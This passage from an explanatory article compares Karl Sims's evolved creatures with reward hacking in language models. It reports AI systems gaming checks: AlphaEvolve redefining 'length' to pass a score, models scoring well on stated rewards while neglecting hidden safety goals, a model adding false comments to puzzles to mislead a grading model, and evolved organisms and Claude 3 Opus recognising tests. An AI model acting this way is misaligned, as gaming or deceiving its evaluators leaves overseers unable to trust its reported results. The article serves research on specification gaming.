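Lehman and colleagues explicitly linked their misspecified fitness functions to AI safety, as concrete examples of how hard it is to predict what a reward will encourage. Researchers also keep public lists of specification gaming, the broader term for meeting a task's literal requirements without doing what its designer wanted. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues as a widely used list of dozens of cases from robotics, simulation and reinforcement learning, in which a program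 learns by trial and error from rewards. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) refers readers to another list.

### The creatures in current work on reward hacking

*AI Finds A Way*, whose authors include Krakovna, Lehman and Clune, uses Sims's toppling walkers to argue that reward hacking isn't specific to one algorithm. Dharna and colleagues compare the walkers with a related exploit of body shape that reinforcement learning produced in a two-dimensional world. They also mention a six-legged robot that walked upside down and a humanoid that slid on its hips.

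The two-dimensional case is the closest match. The six-legged robot is a weaker example, because the experimenters had asked for the fastest gait at every level of foot contact, including none. Lehman and colleagues had listed that robot as a valid solution that exceeded expectations.

Dharna and colleagues describe the walking measure and the tall, rigid bodies correctly. But they cite both 1994 papers for the walking test, which only the SIGGRAPH paper covers. They also leave out the relaxation step and the walkers that evolved, so a reader might think Sims never got his creatures to walk.

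The comparison with language models is closest when a program repeatedly selects for a score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studies people using AlphaEvolve, which evolves computer programs much as Sims evolved creatures but uses a language model to make the mutations. One user reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of "length". Users have to close such loopholes themselves, as Sims did. An AI reviewer checks for common hacks before a run and catches some, but others still appear often. A language model can rewrite a definition in one step, without the gradual changes that Sims's random mutations needed to lengthen a body.

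The comparison with Sims's creatures is weaker when a language model exploits a task it was never trained on. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats this behaviour in deployment as a separate subject from reward hacking during training, though one may often cause the other. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* reports that leading models, without any training on the task, score well on the stated reward while doing worse on hidden safety goals. Sims's creatures couldn't do this. A tower moved to the swimming test would just float, because it has no way to work out what the new test rewards.

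Language models can also influence how their work is scored. Dharna and colleagues describe a model that wrote programming puzzles and added comments falsely claiming that they required certain skills. A second model, which sorted the puzzles by skill, classified them according to those comments. Sims's creatures could change how they moved but not how their fitness was calculated. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for exploits that target the reward or the way it is measured, and treats specification gaming as the broader term. The towers are a borderline case under that definition because they exploited a gap in the measure without interfering with it.

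Simple programs can evolve responses to tests. Charles Ofria tested digital organisms separately and eliminated any that copied themselves faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves while it ran. This took generations of selection, whereas a language model can remark on a test the first time it sees one. When Anthropic researchers hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a long set of unrelated documents, Claude 3 Opus found it and suggested that someone might have put it there to see whether the model was paying attention.
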